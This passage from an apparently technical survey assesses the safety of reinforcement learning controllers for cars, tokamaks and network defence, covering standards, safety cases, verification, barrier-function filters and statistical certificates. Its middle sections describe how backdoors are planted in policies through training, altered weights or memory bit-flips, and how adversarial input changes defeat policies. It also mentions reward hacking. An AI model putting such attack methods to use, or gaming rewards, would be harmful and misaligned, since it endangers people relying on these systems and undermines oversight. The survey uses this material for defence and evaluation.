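Masukawa and colleagues also trained a more conventional attacker with PPO, and it raised the defenders' losses by only 36% on average. HMARL4 did much better against it than against the standard attacker. A developer who tested only with this attacker might have concluded that the defenders were fairly robust.

In CyberWheel, a second simulator, the language-model attacker reduced a defender's score from 4,575 to 36, and the PPO attacker reduced it to −66. However, the defender earns points for luring the attacker to decoys, so an attacker that learns to avoid them can greatly lower the score without damaging more servers.

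These attacks were all run in simulators against defenders whose policies were fixed, and the attackers could practise repeatedly on the exact policy they would face. An intruder would rarely get that chance on a company's live network, but might get it by obtaining a copy of a commercial defender and attacking it in private.

### Backdoors planted in training

A backdoor is behaviour that a policy shows only when a particular trigger appears in its observations. An attacker creates one by tampering with training so that the policy associates the trigger with a chosen action but otherwise behaves normally. A driving policy with a backdoor might drive well for millions of miles but ignore a red light when a certain pattern is visible beside it.

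Ordinary tests are very unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger. Suppose the trigger is one specific pattern across 20 yes-or-no alerts. If the alerts were independent and equally likely to be on or off, the pattern would appear by chance about once in a million observations, but an attacker could produce it at will.

A backdoor could enter wherever a developer relies on somebody else's work. Whoever controls a simulator controls the situations and rewards that a policy learns from. Pretrained weights, which researchers routinely download, are another route. Masukawa's team, for example, used published weights for three of its four CAGE 4 defenders. There is no sign that anyone had tampered with those weights, but the defenders' scores could not have ruled it out. Suppliers of software libraries and computer hardware could also insert a backdoor.

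*Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, demonstrates three attacks that need less access than earlier ones. The first corrupts the component that stores a policy's experience during training, without changing the main program. The second alters the weights after training and needs no training data. The third flips bits in the computer's memory while a policy trained without tampering is running. The backdoored policies kept performing well on ordinary inputs, and the attacks evaded leading defences that try to clean a policy's inputs or weights.

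These defences often rely on the trigger looking out of place. Vyas shows that a trigger can resemble a normal part of the scene, and proposes monitoring the network's internal activity. In MiniGrid, a simple grid-world simulator, the best classifier ranked a triggered case above an ordinary one about 98% of the time. That is a strong result for a classifier, but a monitor makes many decisions. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate that checked a car's policy ten times a second would raise 360 false alarms an hour.

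Network defence and driving motivate Vyas's thesis, but Vyas tested the attacks and the monitor only in MiniGrid and Atari games and left both applications to future work. The thesis shows that backdoors can survive existing defences in games, but it does not measure how well they would work in a car or a network defender.

### Small errors that add up

Attackers who can change a policy's observations do not need to change them much. Suppose a controller adds up n sensor readings with equal weights, and each reading is wrong by a small amount ε. If the signs of the errors are random, they mostly cancel:

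typical random error = ε√n, worst-case error = εn

In a weighted sum of n inputs, the worst-case change shifts the output √n times as much as typical random noise of the same overall size. For the 114 magnetic sensors used by one DIII-D policy, that is about 11 times as much. A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum but behaves much like one for small changes. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) found that deliberate changes were about ten times as effective as random noise. A policy that tolerates random noise may therefore still fail under attack.

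*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports that policies trained with three algorithms on four Atari games were all vulnerable to adversarial changes to their input. A change designed to mislead one policy often misled others trained for the same game, so keeping a policy's weights secret is not enough to protect it.

One defence is to train for the worst case. With δ for the change to the observations and ε for its maximum size, the aim becomes

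max over policies π of [ min over changes δ no larger than ε of J(π, δ) ]

where J is the expected return. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, reports that this kind of training produced more robust policies than earlier defences, again in Atari games. The result covers only changes within the chosen limit, and training can only approximate the worst of them. *Position* (2025) describes the wider pattern in machine learning: researchers design a defence against specific attacks, and others then find a new attack that defeats it.

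The Atari results do not carry over directly to cars. Gleave and colleagues note that a pedestrian or another driver cannot alter arbitrary pixels in a camera image and can affect it only by doing something physically possible. Several types of sensor make deception harder still, but a safety layer that relies on the same perception as the policy could be fooled too.

Some driving experiments attack the policy through the behaviour of other vehicles instead. Gleave and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Behzadan and Munir that tested autonomous vehicles against an adversarial car. Feng and colleagues trained traffic to provoke crashes, which could serve the same purpose. However, their correction for how often dangerous manoeuvres occur naturally does not apply to a deliberate attack, because the attacker chooses how often they occur.

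### Tokamak controllers with missing or noisy sensors

Researchers have tested tokamak policies with missing and noisy sensors, but there appears to be no published test with deliberately falsified readings. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* describes a DIII-D policy trained with a random 30% of the magnetic sensors switched off in each episode. The policy received average values in their place and no indication of which ones were missing. In simulation, with the 33 sensors that had been unavailable at DIII-D switched off, its average shape error was 4.1 cm. The error was 3.4 cm for a policy trained for exactly that set of sensors and 5.4 cm for one trained with only 10% switched off.

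The researchers then ran the policy on DIII-D in two discharges. In one, the X-point was off by 6.9 cm, compared with 2.8 cm or less in two simulators. They suggest that the raw magnetic readings may contain a constant offset, which the usual shape reconstruction corrects but the policy does not. If so, a steady error in readings that look normal is harder for the policy to handle than a missing sensor. The researchers kept the same sensors off throughout each run and left sensor failures partway through a discharge to future work.

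Such failures also matter for the alarms around a controller. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* tested learned models on records from the British tokamak MAST. When sensors failed just before a disruption, one network detected none of the disruptions. Simply filling the gaps with average values raised its detection rate to 100%, but that rate does not show how many false alarms the network also raised.

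*Praxist* (2026) adds random noise to 64 simulated magnetic sensors in a control task modelled on MAST Upgrade. By the calculation above, the worst combination of errors of that size could affect a simple controller about eight times as much as a typical random combination.

An attacker who can already command a tokamak's coils does not need to deceive the policy that controls them. Feeding the policy false sensor readings is more useful when the sensors are less well protected than the commands, or when the attacker wants sabotage to look like a control fault.

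### Adaptive tests, provenance and disclosure

Developers who want evidence about deliberate attacks need testers who adapt to the policy. A team that did not build the policy should train new attackers against the exact version the owner plans to use. It should try several methods, since the language model found much in CAGE 4 that the PPO attacker missed. It should also keep some attackers out of the policy's own training, because Go programs that beat familiar attackers still lost to new ones.

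The team should report the worst result and how much computing it took to find. An average over attackers is misleading because a real attacker can repeat whichever attack works. For the same reason, the rule of three does not bound the risk here. Each retrained version needs a new search, although the team can first test it against the old attackers with little computing.

Provenance means a record of where each simulator, library and set of weights came from, and who could change it. A digital fingerprint of the approved weights would reveal later changes to the file, but not a backdoor that was already there when the owner took the fingerprint. A check at start-up would miss changes made afterwards in the computer's memory. An owner can also retrain the policy from trusted components, but comparing scores would prove little. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP three times by the same procedure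 and got very different results without any tampering.

Published results should state what access the attacker had, which version it attacked, how long it trained, and what would have happened without the policy. Masukawa and colleagues released their code and argue that openness is safer than hoping attackers will not develop such methods. If a defender already protects real networks, testers would have good reason to tell its developer first and publish the working attack only after the developer has fixed the flaw. KataGo's developer used the published attacks to improve the program, and Tseng and colleagues could then show that the repair was incomplete. Outsiders have no comparable record for commercial driving software. Waymo's release criteria cover cybersecurity, but outsiders cannot tell how hard its testers tried to make a release fail.

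## Safety standards and a safety case for a reinforcement learning component

Carmakers use safety standards to combine attack results, crash records and simulator scores into a decision about a policy, and some also write a safety case. Most of the standards were not designed for learned controllers, and researchers have only recently adapted the methods behind them to reinforcement learning.

### What the road-vehicle standards cover

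ISO 26262, last revised in full in 2018, deals with faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rate each one by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how well the driver could control it. The worse the rating, the stricter the development requirements. This method suits a broken sensor or a computer error, but not the Tartu policy that drove round a red light through the oncoming lane, because nothing was broken and the network worked as training had shaped it.

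ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, explain that developers look for "triggering conditions", situations that expose a weakness in the system. The developers then change the design or narrow the operating domain, as Waymo did when it kept its cars away from places likely to flood. They must also argue that undiscovered triggering conditions are rare enough, but the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit.

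ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. It describes AI as too varied and fast-changing for detailed requirements, so it concentrates on helping developers build a safety argument for each project. It covers AI that performs a driving function or serves as a safety mechanism, which would include a learned safety layer like Waymo's. One part explains how to derive requirements for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, but no heading in the table of contents mentions reinforcement learning.

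ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026. In March it registered proposals for a successor series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* (ISO, 2026). The second part would set general requirements for any kind of AI, and later parts could add requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, covers autonomous products that work without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must address, but does not set a required level of driving performance. None of the four documents was written specifically for reinforcement learning, and following them does not give a vehicle legal approval.

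### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The paper's running example is a simulated delivery vehicle with two independently driven wheels. The vehicle must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and should spend little time in eight unsafe zones that could damage its cargo. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

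The first stage, scoping, is the same as for supervised learning. The developers describe the vehicle and its surroundings, and write safety requirements that would apply whatever technology did the steering:

- SR1: the vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions.
- SR2: it spends no more than 20 time steps of a mission in unsafe zones.
- SR3: it hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

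In the second stage, the developers turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the learned component. For a supervised network that detects pedestrians, a requirement might limit the share of images in which it misses one. A reinforcement learning policy rarely has a single correct action in each state, because heading towards an unsafe zone is harmless if the vehicle turns away in time, so its requirements have to apply to whole journeys. Since this policy controls the vehicle completely, its requirements are the same as the vehicle's. The developers also flag that SR2 and SR3 conflict with reaching the goal, so that the engineers know the reward will have to balance these aims.

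The third stage deals with data. In supervised learning, developers check that a dataset is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. A reinforcement learning policy helps generate its own data, so there is no fixed dataset to check. Imrie and colleagues place the objects at random in every episode, but this does not guarantee balanced data. For example, a policy that has learned to avoid the obstacle collects little data close to it. The stage produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of datasets. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers so that they cannot tune the policy to pass it. The simulator also needs checking, because it must reproduce the real vehicle's behaviour and cover its operating domain. Imrie and colleagues' example assumes that the simulator is perfect.

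Training takes place in the fourth stage. The policy receives 48 range-sensor readings and sets the speeds of the two wheels. It learns by deep deterministic policy gradients, the method used for the lane-keeping car in 2018. The reward function gives credit for progress towards the goal and is meant to deduct 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The developers must record it along with the network's design, because of the risk of reward hacking. This function, for example, omits SR2's limit, so the 21st step in an unsafe zone is penalised no more than the first. The penalty for 100 such steps equals that for one collision.

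In the fifth stage, the verification team tests the finished policy. The team ran 500 random trials and 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 runs to estimate a simplified Markov model of the vehicle, and calculated results from the model. Because a reinforcement learning policy has no correct answers to compare outputs with, as supervised learning does, verifiers have to measure what happens over a journey, and the reward is not a sufficient measure.

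| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, 250 trials near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, Markov model | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed the first two requirements near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage. The hidden verification plan revealed this problem, which the developers' own random trials had not.

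The sixth stage, deployment, therefore remains hypothetical. The developers would test the policy as part of the whole delivery system and log its errors. For a supervised network, they could log individual wrong outputs, but for a policy they would need to log the sequence of states, because the mistake that causes a crash may come many steps earlier. The log could also reveal reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load.

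### The argument and its weakest link

The top-level claim would be that the policy is acceptably safe for steering this vehicle in the described environment. The developers' random trials support that claim as follows.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| SR1: at least 60% of missions succeed | 602 successes in 1,000 trials | The result is not luck |
| SR2: no mission exceeds 20 steps in unsafe zones | An average of 15.9 steps | Every mission is close to the average |
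| SR3: at most 10% of missions end in a collision | A collision rate of 7.6% | Missions seldom start near the obstacle |

The argument is weakest for SR2, because an average can be below a limit even when many missions exceed it. If half the missions spent 2 steps in unsafe zones and the other half spent 30, the average would be 16, but half of all missions would break the limit. The developers can easily fix this by counting how many trials exceeded 20 steps. If the vehicle were real, the assumption of a perfect simulator would be a more serious weakness, since all three claims depend on it. The York team plans to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

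The evidence for SR1 is also too weak to make either the pass or the failure conclusive. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would have about a 23% chance of succeeding at least 602 times, and one that exactly met the requirement would have about a 24% chance of doing as badly as this vehicle did near the obstacle. If the true rate is 60.4%, showing with 95% confidence that it exceeds 60% would take roughly 40,000 trials, which is feasible in a simulator.

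SR3 is better supported in the random trials. Near the obstacle, however, 19 collisions in 250 trials give a 95% upper bound on the collision rate of about 11%, slightly above the limit.

About 32% of the developers' trials ended with neither a success nor a collision, so the vehicle must have run out of energy. Successful missions took only about 89 steps on average, so the vehicle was probably getting stuck rather than driving slowly. Reviewers should ask where it gets stuck, because a vehicle that stops in an unsafe zone could damage its cargo.

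### A safety case for a model car

*Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024), a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, applies the original AMLAS to a policy that other researchers had already trained. The policy drives a Quanser QCar, a small model car, across a junction without traffic lights. Up to three other cars approach at the same time, and the policy is not given their driving style, which may be cautious or aggressive.

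Sivakumar began with a hazard analysis based on ISO 26262, which produced two safety goals: preventing collisions with other vehicles and preventing unintended acceleration. These led to requirements such as slowing down if another car is already in the collision area. One requirement is a success rate of at least 96% in avoiding collisions, and another is that the car perform as expected in every situation within its operating domain.

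The thesis supports these requirements with the original researchers' results from four scenarios, all without a collision. If each scenario counts as one trial, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 53%. Supporting the 96% requirement at the same confidence level would take 74 trials without a collision. A small set of scenarios could not establish that the car copes with every situation.

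The case also covers only three of the six AMLAS stages: scoping, requirements and deployment. Sivakumar chose these because the system was already built and working. But many of the problems specific to reinforcement learning arise in the omitted stages, which cover the simulator, the reward and independent verification. The thesis shows how to organise a safety argument around an existing policy and gives other researchers a complete example to criticise, but it is not good evidence that the car is safe.

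### Hazard analysis for a policy

A safety case can deal only with hazards that somebody has identified. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts draw a diagram of the controllers and what they control, then ask how each command could cause harm. A command might be missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or applied too briefly or for too long.

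*From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes how analysts applied STPA to an experimental reinforcement learning controller for insulin injections. But a single network has no separate modules for planning or obstacle avoidance to place in STPA's control diagram. In *RL-STPA* (2026), Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues therefore divide the mission instead of the controller. They train the policy on the complete task, then test it on each phase separately while varying conditions such as wind, sensor noise and delays. They use the failures they find to limit where the policy may operate or to change its reward and training.

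Their example is a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest and must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles. They divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. In the obstacle tests, the drone had to get past a tree to a target on the other side. They did 20 runs at each wind speed.

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
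| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The success rate was 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. They conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with similar obstacles and winds up to 4.5 m/s.

Their own results do not support this. The drone came closer than 0.25 m to a single tree even in still air, which breaks the first safety constraint they set. The success rate does not reflect this because any run in which the drone got past the tree counted as a success. With one failure in 20 runs at 4.5 m/s, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 22%. The result at 18 m/s raises doubts about the simulator. The drone is modelled on the Crazyflie, which weighs less than 30 g and would probably be blown away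 by a real gale.

Testing phases separately makes the analysis manageable, but it can hide problems that start in an earlier phase. If every obstacle test starts the drone from a prepared position, the tests miss cases where a poor decision during navigation brings it to the tree too fast. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose training with gradually stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they do not report whether this worked. Their method found weaknesses in the policy, though they acknowledge that it cannot guarantee finding them all.

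### The objection that safety cases become paperwork

Critics object that the people who write a safety case usually already believe the system is safe, and so collect evidence that supports that belief. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that those involved in the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

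Learned policies make this easier, because the same developers may choose the reward, the simulator and the tests. Convincing text also takes little effort to produce. In another part of Sivakumar's thesis, GPT-4 wrote versions of three published safety cases, and human raters found them moderately or mostly reasonable. GPT-4 had not tested any of the systems, so an argument that sounds reasonable is little evidence of safety.

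*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that developers can overestimate safety if their argument ignores the quality of the test data or the time a system spends outside its intended scope. Suppose tests show that a component fails in 0.1% of cases within its scope, but 2% of the cases it meets in use fall outside it. If nothing is known about how the component performs in those cases, its overall failure rate could be as high as 2.1%, about 21 times the tested rate.

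One reply is independent review. The York paper contains errors that a careful reviewer would catch. As printed, its reward formula subtracts a negative cost, so the vehicle would gain 10 points for hitting the obstacle. The formulas for checking the Markov model also swap the codes for a collision and a success, so they require a collision probability of at least 60%. The reported results suggest that the software used the intended versions, but in a real project somebody would have to check. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose that government bodies or accredited third parties validate safety cases, and that a registry keep the validated versions. Their proposal is mainly for generative AI but would also suit control policies. Reviewers would still need access to the evidence.

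Safety case writers can also state their doubts. Burton and McDermid use the term "assurance uncertainty" for doubts about the argument itself, including whether its evidence is valid and its reasoning complete. Beside each claim, the writers can record what would make it false and how they checked. For SR2, they would record that a low average can conceal long stays in unsafe zones, and that they checked by counting those stays. This gives reviewers something specific to dispute, though it covers only doubts that somebody has thought of.

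Monitoring in service can produce evidence against a safety claim whatever the developer believes, and ISO/PAS 8800 includes periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument. Monitoring works best if the developer decides in advance which results would invalidate a claim. For example, if the delivery vehicle had 17 collisions in its first 100 real missions, the developer should withdraw SR3, because a vehicle that met the 10% limit would have at most about a 2% chance of 17 or more. Waymo's school-bus violations are similar evidence against a claim that its cars obey the law around school buses. But monitoring comes too late to prevent the first accident, so preventing rare and severe accidents depends mainly on independent review before release.

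### Fusion and network defence

The published papers on policies for TCV, DIII-D and EXL-50U do not present a safety case, and nor do the Swedish cyber-range study and the public summaries of Britain's defence programme. The developers may have written safety cases privately. Sivakumar notes that owners often withhold them because they can reveal a system's design to competitors or attackers, and a network's owner has a particularly good reason to keep one private.

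A safety case for a tokamak policy would need claims about complete discharges, such as how often the policy causes a disruption, and the published tracking errors cannot support such claims. A safety case for a network defender would have to cover the harm it does when nobody is attacking. QinetiQ's four kinds of test run could supply evidence about that harm if the company published the results in enough detail.

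## Verification, statistical certificates and fallback controllers

Test runs alone cannot support the strictest claims in a safety case, because the number of runs needed grows as the permitted failure rate shrinks. Developers can also constrain a policy during training, prove that it stays within limits, or calculate a statistical bound on its errors. Each method depends on an assumption that may be false in use, so engineers often add a simpler controller that can take over.

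### Constraints during training

An ordinary reward mixes safety with other aims, so the designer has to decide in advance how much progress a collision is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning separates the two. The designer adds a cost function C, which might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a limit d. The policy should then

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

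A common method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of [ J_R(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d ) ]

where J_R and J_C are the expected reward and cost. Training raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The designer chooses how much harm to accept and does not have to guess which penalty would achieve it.

The limit applies to an average, which permits rare disasters. Suppose C measures damage and the limit is 1 unit per trip. Policy A does 1 unit of damage on every trip. Policy B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing 1,000 units of damage on each trip and otherwise does none. Both meet the limit. A limit on the average of the worst 5% of trips would distinguish them, since that average is 1 for A and 20 for B. But the disaster has to occur in the training data to affect the measured average, and a batch of 1,000 trips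 with policy B has a 37% chance of containing none.

Discounting also makes late accidents count for little. With γ = 0.99, a collision after 500 steps adds less than 1% as much to the discounted cost as an immediate one.

Constraints still help, but meeting them in training does not certify that a policy will be safe in use. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) compared training methods in simulations of a papermaking line and a chemical plant. Of the policies trained with ordinary PPO, 29.4% were unsafe in use, compared with 11.4% to 14.2% for three constrained methods.

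### Following every possible path

Reachability analysis can prove that a sequence of decisions never ends in an unsafe state. Let g(x) be the next state when the policy controls a model of the plant from state x. The analysis starts with a set X₀ of possible starting states and repeatedly calculates a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain every possible next state:

Xₜ₊₁ ⊇ g(Xₜ)

If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no path from X₀ reaches one within the steps calculated. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a program can calculate such sets by bounding each operation in the network and the plant model.

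For example, a car might be 50 to 51 m from an obstacle and travelling at 10 to 11 m/s. After 0.1 seconds at constant speed, it is 48.9 to 50 m away. If the program records only the range of each quantity, later sets include impossible combinations, such as a distance of 48.9 m with a speed of 10 m/s, when only a car travelling at 11 m/s could have got that close. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early tools often overestimated the reachable states considerably. Newer ones split the starting set into smaller pieces and try again. They return a proof, a counterexample or no answer, in which case the system may still be safe.

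The systems that researchers can verify this way are still small. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested their program CLIPPER and five others on 12 standard problems. CLIPPER certified six of the eight problems whose requirements hold, and none of the other programs certified either of the remaining two. The largest systems it certified had six state variables, and no program could verify a quadrotor with 12. For comparison, the TCV policy takes 92 measurements as input, and Gigaflow's network has six million parameters.

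One of the six certified systems is a cruise controller with five layers of 20 units. It follows a car that starts between 79 and 100 m ahead and brakes at about 2 m/s². CLIPPER took half a second to prove that the gap never falls below 10 m plus the distance travelled in 1.4 seconds. But the proof covers only five seconds of driving and does not apply if the car in front brakes harder.

Verification is much harder when the system relies on a camera. Akinwande and colleagues also examined an emergency braking system that receives images from a generative network instead of a real camera. Earlier work had left 3,868 of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed undecided, and CLIPPER reduced this to 2,752. For all but 11 of the newly settled combinations, calculating the car's motion was enough, because the car would stop in time even if the network never commanded braking. The other 11 required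 analysing the network, so those proofs hold only for the generated images, which may differ from what a camera would record.

### What an inaccurate model does to a proof

Nearly all the standard problems assume that the plant follows its equations exactly. Suppose instead that the model is wrong by up to ε at each step, and that the system can multiply an existing error by L before the next step. After T steps, the real state may differ from the predicted one by

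ε(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1)

With an error of 1 cm per step, L = 1.05 and 50 steps, the difference can reach 2.1 m. A proof that the modelled car stops 1 m short of an obstacle would then not rule out a collision.

Engineers can include such errors in the proof. Li and colleagues give conditions under which a system stays in a safe region despite any disturbance up to a stated size. Someone still has to establish that size for the real machine. Allowing for larger disturbances also enlarges the sets, so the program is more likely to find no proof.

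### Barrier functions

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed number of steps, whereas a barrier function can cover an unlimited period. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the defining condition for a system whose state changes at the rate f(x) + B(x)u, where u is the action. In its simplest form, with a constant α > 0, the condition is

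max over permitted u of ∇h(x)·( f(x) + B(x)u ) ≥ −αh(x)

The left side is the highest rate of change in h that any permitted action can produce. The condition therefore guarantees that some permitted action keeps h from falling faster than the rate αh. If the controller always chooses such an action, h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), and so never becomes negative.

For a car heading for a stationary obstacle, h can be the distance left over after an emergency stop:

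h = d − v²/(2b)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the strongest available braking. Full braking keeps h constant, so a suitable action exists everywhere in the safe set. The condition limits the car's acceleration a to

a ≤ −b(1 − αh/v)

If v = 15 m/s, b = 6 m/s² and α = 1 per second, then at 40 m, h is 21.25 m and the car may still accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s². At 25 m, h is 6.25 m and the car must brake at 3.5 m/s² or more.

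A safety filter enforces this limit by making the smallest sufficient change to the policy's action. If the policy proposes braking at 2 m/s² from 25 m away, the filter raises this to 3.5 m/s², but it would leave a proposal of 5 m/s² unchanged. The policy can be any size because the proof covers only the filter and the car.

The proof still depends on the model. At 15 m/s, the filter accepts 18.75 m as enough room to stop. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the car would hit the obstacle at 8.7 m/s (31 km/h).

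Finding a suitable h is also difficult for complicated systems, as *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes. A filter can also make a system settle at the wrong point or circle endlessly, and *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses both problems. A vehicle that does either will not complete its journey, even though it has broken no safety limit.

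### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction gives a statistical bound without a model of the plant or the network. Suppose a car's software predicts where a pedestrian will walk. The developers record N runs and note the largest prediction error in each. They then sort the errors and take the one in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is now the accepted chance of a larger error, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 m, the next run's error will be at most 0.8 m with at least 95% probability.

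The next run's error brings the total to 100 errors. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the results is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest.

The 95% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. By the usual formula for ranked samples, about one set in 40 would produce a bound that later runs exceed more than 10% of the time. The method does not limit the size of errors that exceed the bound. A bound that fails only once in a million runs requires at least 999,999 calibration runs.

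Exchangeability fails when the software changes. A pedestrian may step back from a car that approaches faster than the old version did, so prediction errors recorded with the old version no longer describe the new situation. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues simulated this in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025). The pedestrian was meant to stay within a calculated distance of the predicted path in 90% of runs, but the proportion fell almost to zero when they updated the policy and kept an old calibration. The certificate was no longer valid, though this doesn't mean that the car hit the pedestrian in the other runs.

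Their remedy adds a margin in proportion to the size of the update:

new distance = calibrated distance + β × largest change in the car's commands

Here β bounds how strongly the pedestrian can react to a change in those commands. With this margin, the proportion stayed at the target. The researchers could work out β because they had written the simulated pedestrian's rules, but β would be much harder to work out for real people.

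An adaptive attacker breaks exchangeability without any update, by repeating one of the rare situations that produce an error above 0.8 m.

### Probably approximately safe guarantees

Developers can also use complete runs to estimate which states are safe. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) sampled 1,000 runs of a trained policy and fitted two barrier functions to them, one strict and one lenient. They then generated states between the two boundaries, where the evidence was unclear, and continued training from states likely to lead there.

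The table gives their lower and upper bounds on the probability that a run breaks the safety rules. CartPole is a simulated cart that balances a pole, and Ant is a simulated four-legged robot.

| Task | Before further training | After training on unclear states | After the same amount of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11–41% | 9–18% | 20–45% |
| CartPole | 21–48% | 10–15% | 21–43% |

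Targeted training clearly worked better than more training of the same kind. But an upper bound of 15% or 18% would be unacceptable for a car. The range is also wide for an estimate of the overall violation rate from so many runs. If 100 of 1,000 independent runs broke the rules, simple counting would put the rate between about 7% and 13% with 99.9% confidence. The barrier functions are mainly useful for showing where more training is needed.

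Prashant and Easwaran assume that runs in deployment resemble those in training. They call this assumption trivial, but distribution shift or an attacker would violate it.

### Deploying, abstaining or refusing

An operator has to turn such evidence into a decision. DEPLOY-RL begins with a "deployment contract" that specifies the expected operating conditions, the acceptable failure rate and the fallback controller. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, a policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the scenarios in the contract. A failure is a score below 0.8 on a scale that combines broken limits, the worst outcomes and recovery time.

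The program first searches for conditions that separate success from failure, such as particular amounts of sensor noise or delay. It concentrates on those that the contract makes likely. A small network then turns the results into a risk score p between 0 and 1. To correct this score, the researchers apply conformal calibration to 500 other policies whose safety they have measured separately. The calibration yields a margin q, and the rule is:

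| Decision | Condition | Example with q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | p + q ≤ 0.05 | p = 0.01 |
| Abstain and use the fallback | p ≤ 0.05 but p + q > 0.05 | p = 0.04 |
| Refuse | p > 0.05 | p = 0.20 |

The rule becomes stricter when the risk scores are poor. If the network gave 50 or more unsafe calibration policies a score below 0.95, q would exceed 0.05 and the rule would deploy nothing.

The next table shows the average results for the two simulated plants.

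| Method | Unsafe policies among those deployed | Policies given a definite decision |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| Best competing test, several networks combined | 8.6% | 79.8% |
| Robust model predictive control, a conventional method | 11.2% | 71.4% |

Without the option to abstain, the share of unsafe policies rose to 16.4%. The search took 152 simulated runs, about half as many as two of the competing tests but only 18% fewer than the most efficient one.

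The formal guarantee is weaker than the results. It limits the chance that a policy is both deployed and unsafe to 10%. If the rule deployed only 40% of policies, a quarter of those could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also requires the new policy to be exchangeable with the 500 others. Most developers would violate this condition by training several policies, say 20, and submitting the one with the best simulator score.

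When actual conditions differed from the contract by 30%, 19.4% of deployed policies were unsafe, or 9.2% with regular recalibration. The fallback also needs its own evidence. It is a version of robust model predictive control with tighter limits, and the ordinary version did worse in these tests than the policies DEPLOY-RL approved.

### Shields and the Simplex design

DEPLOY-RL assesses a policy before it goes into use. A shield checks each action while the policy is running and blocks or replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. Examples include the barrier-function filter and the hard limits that prevented collisions in the 2021 highway-driving experiment.

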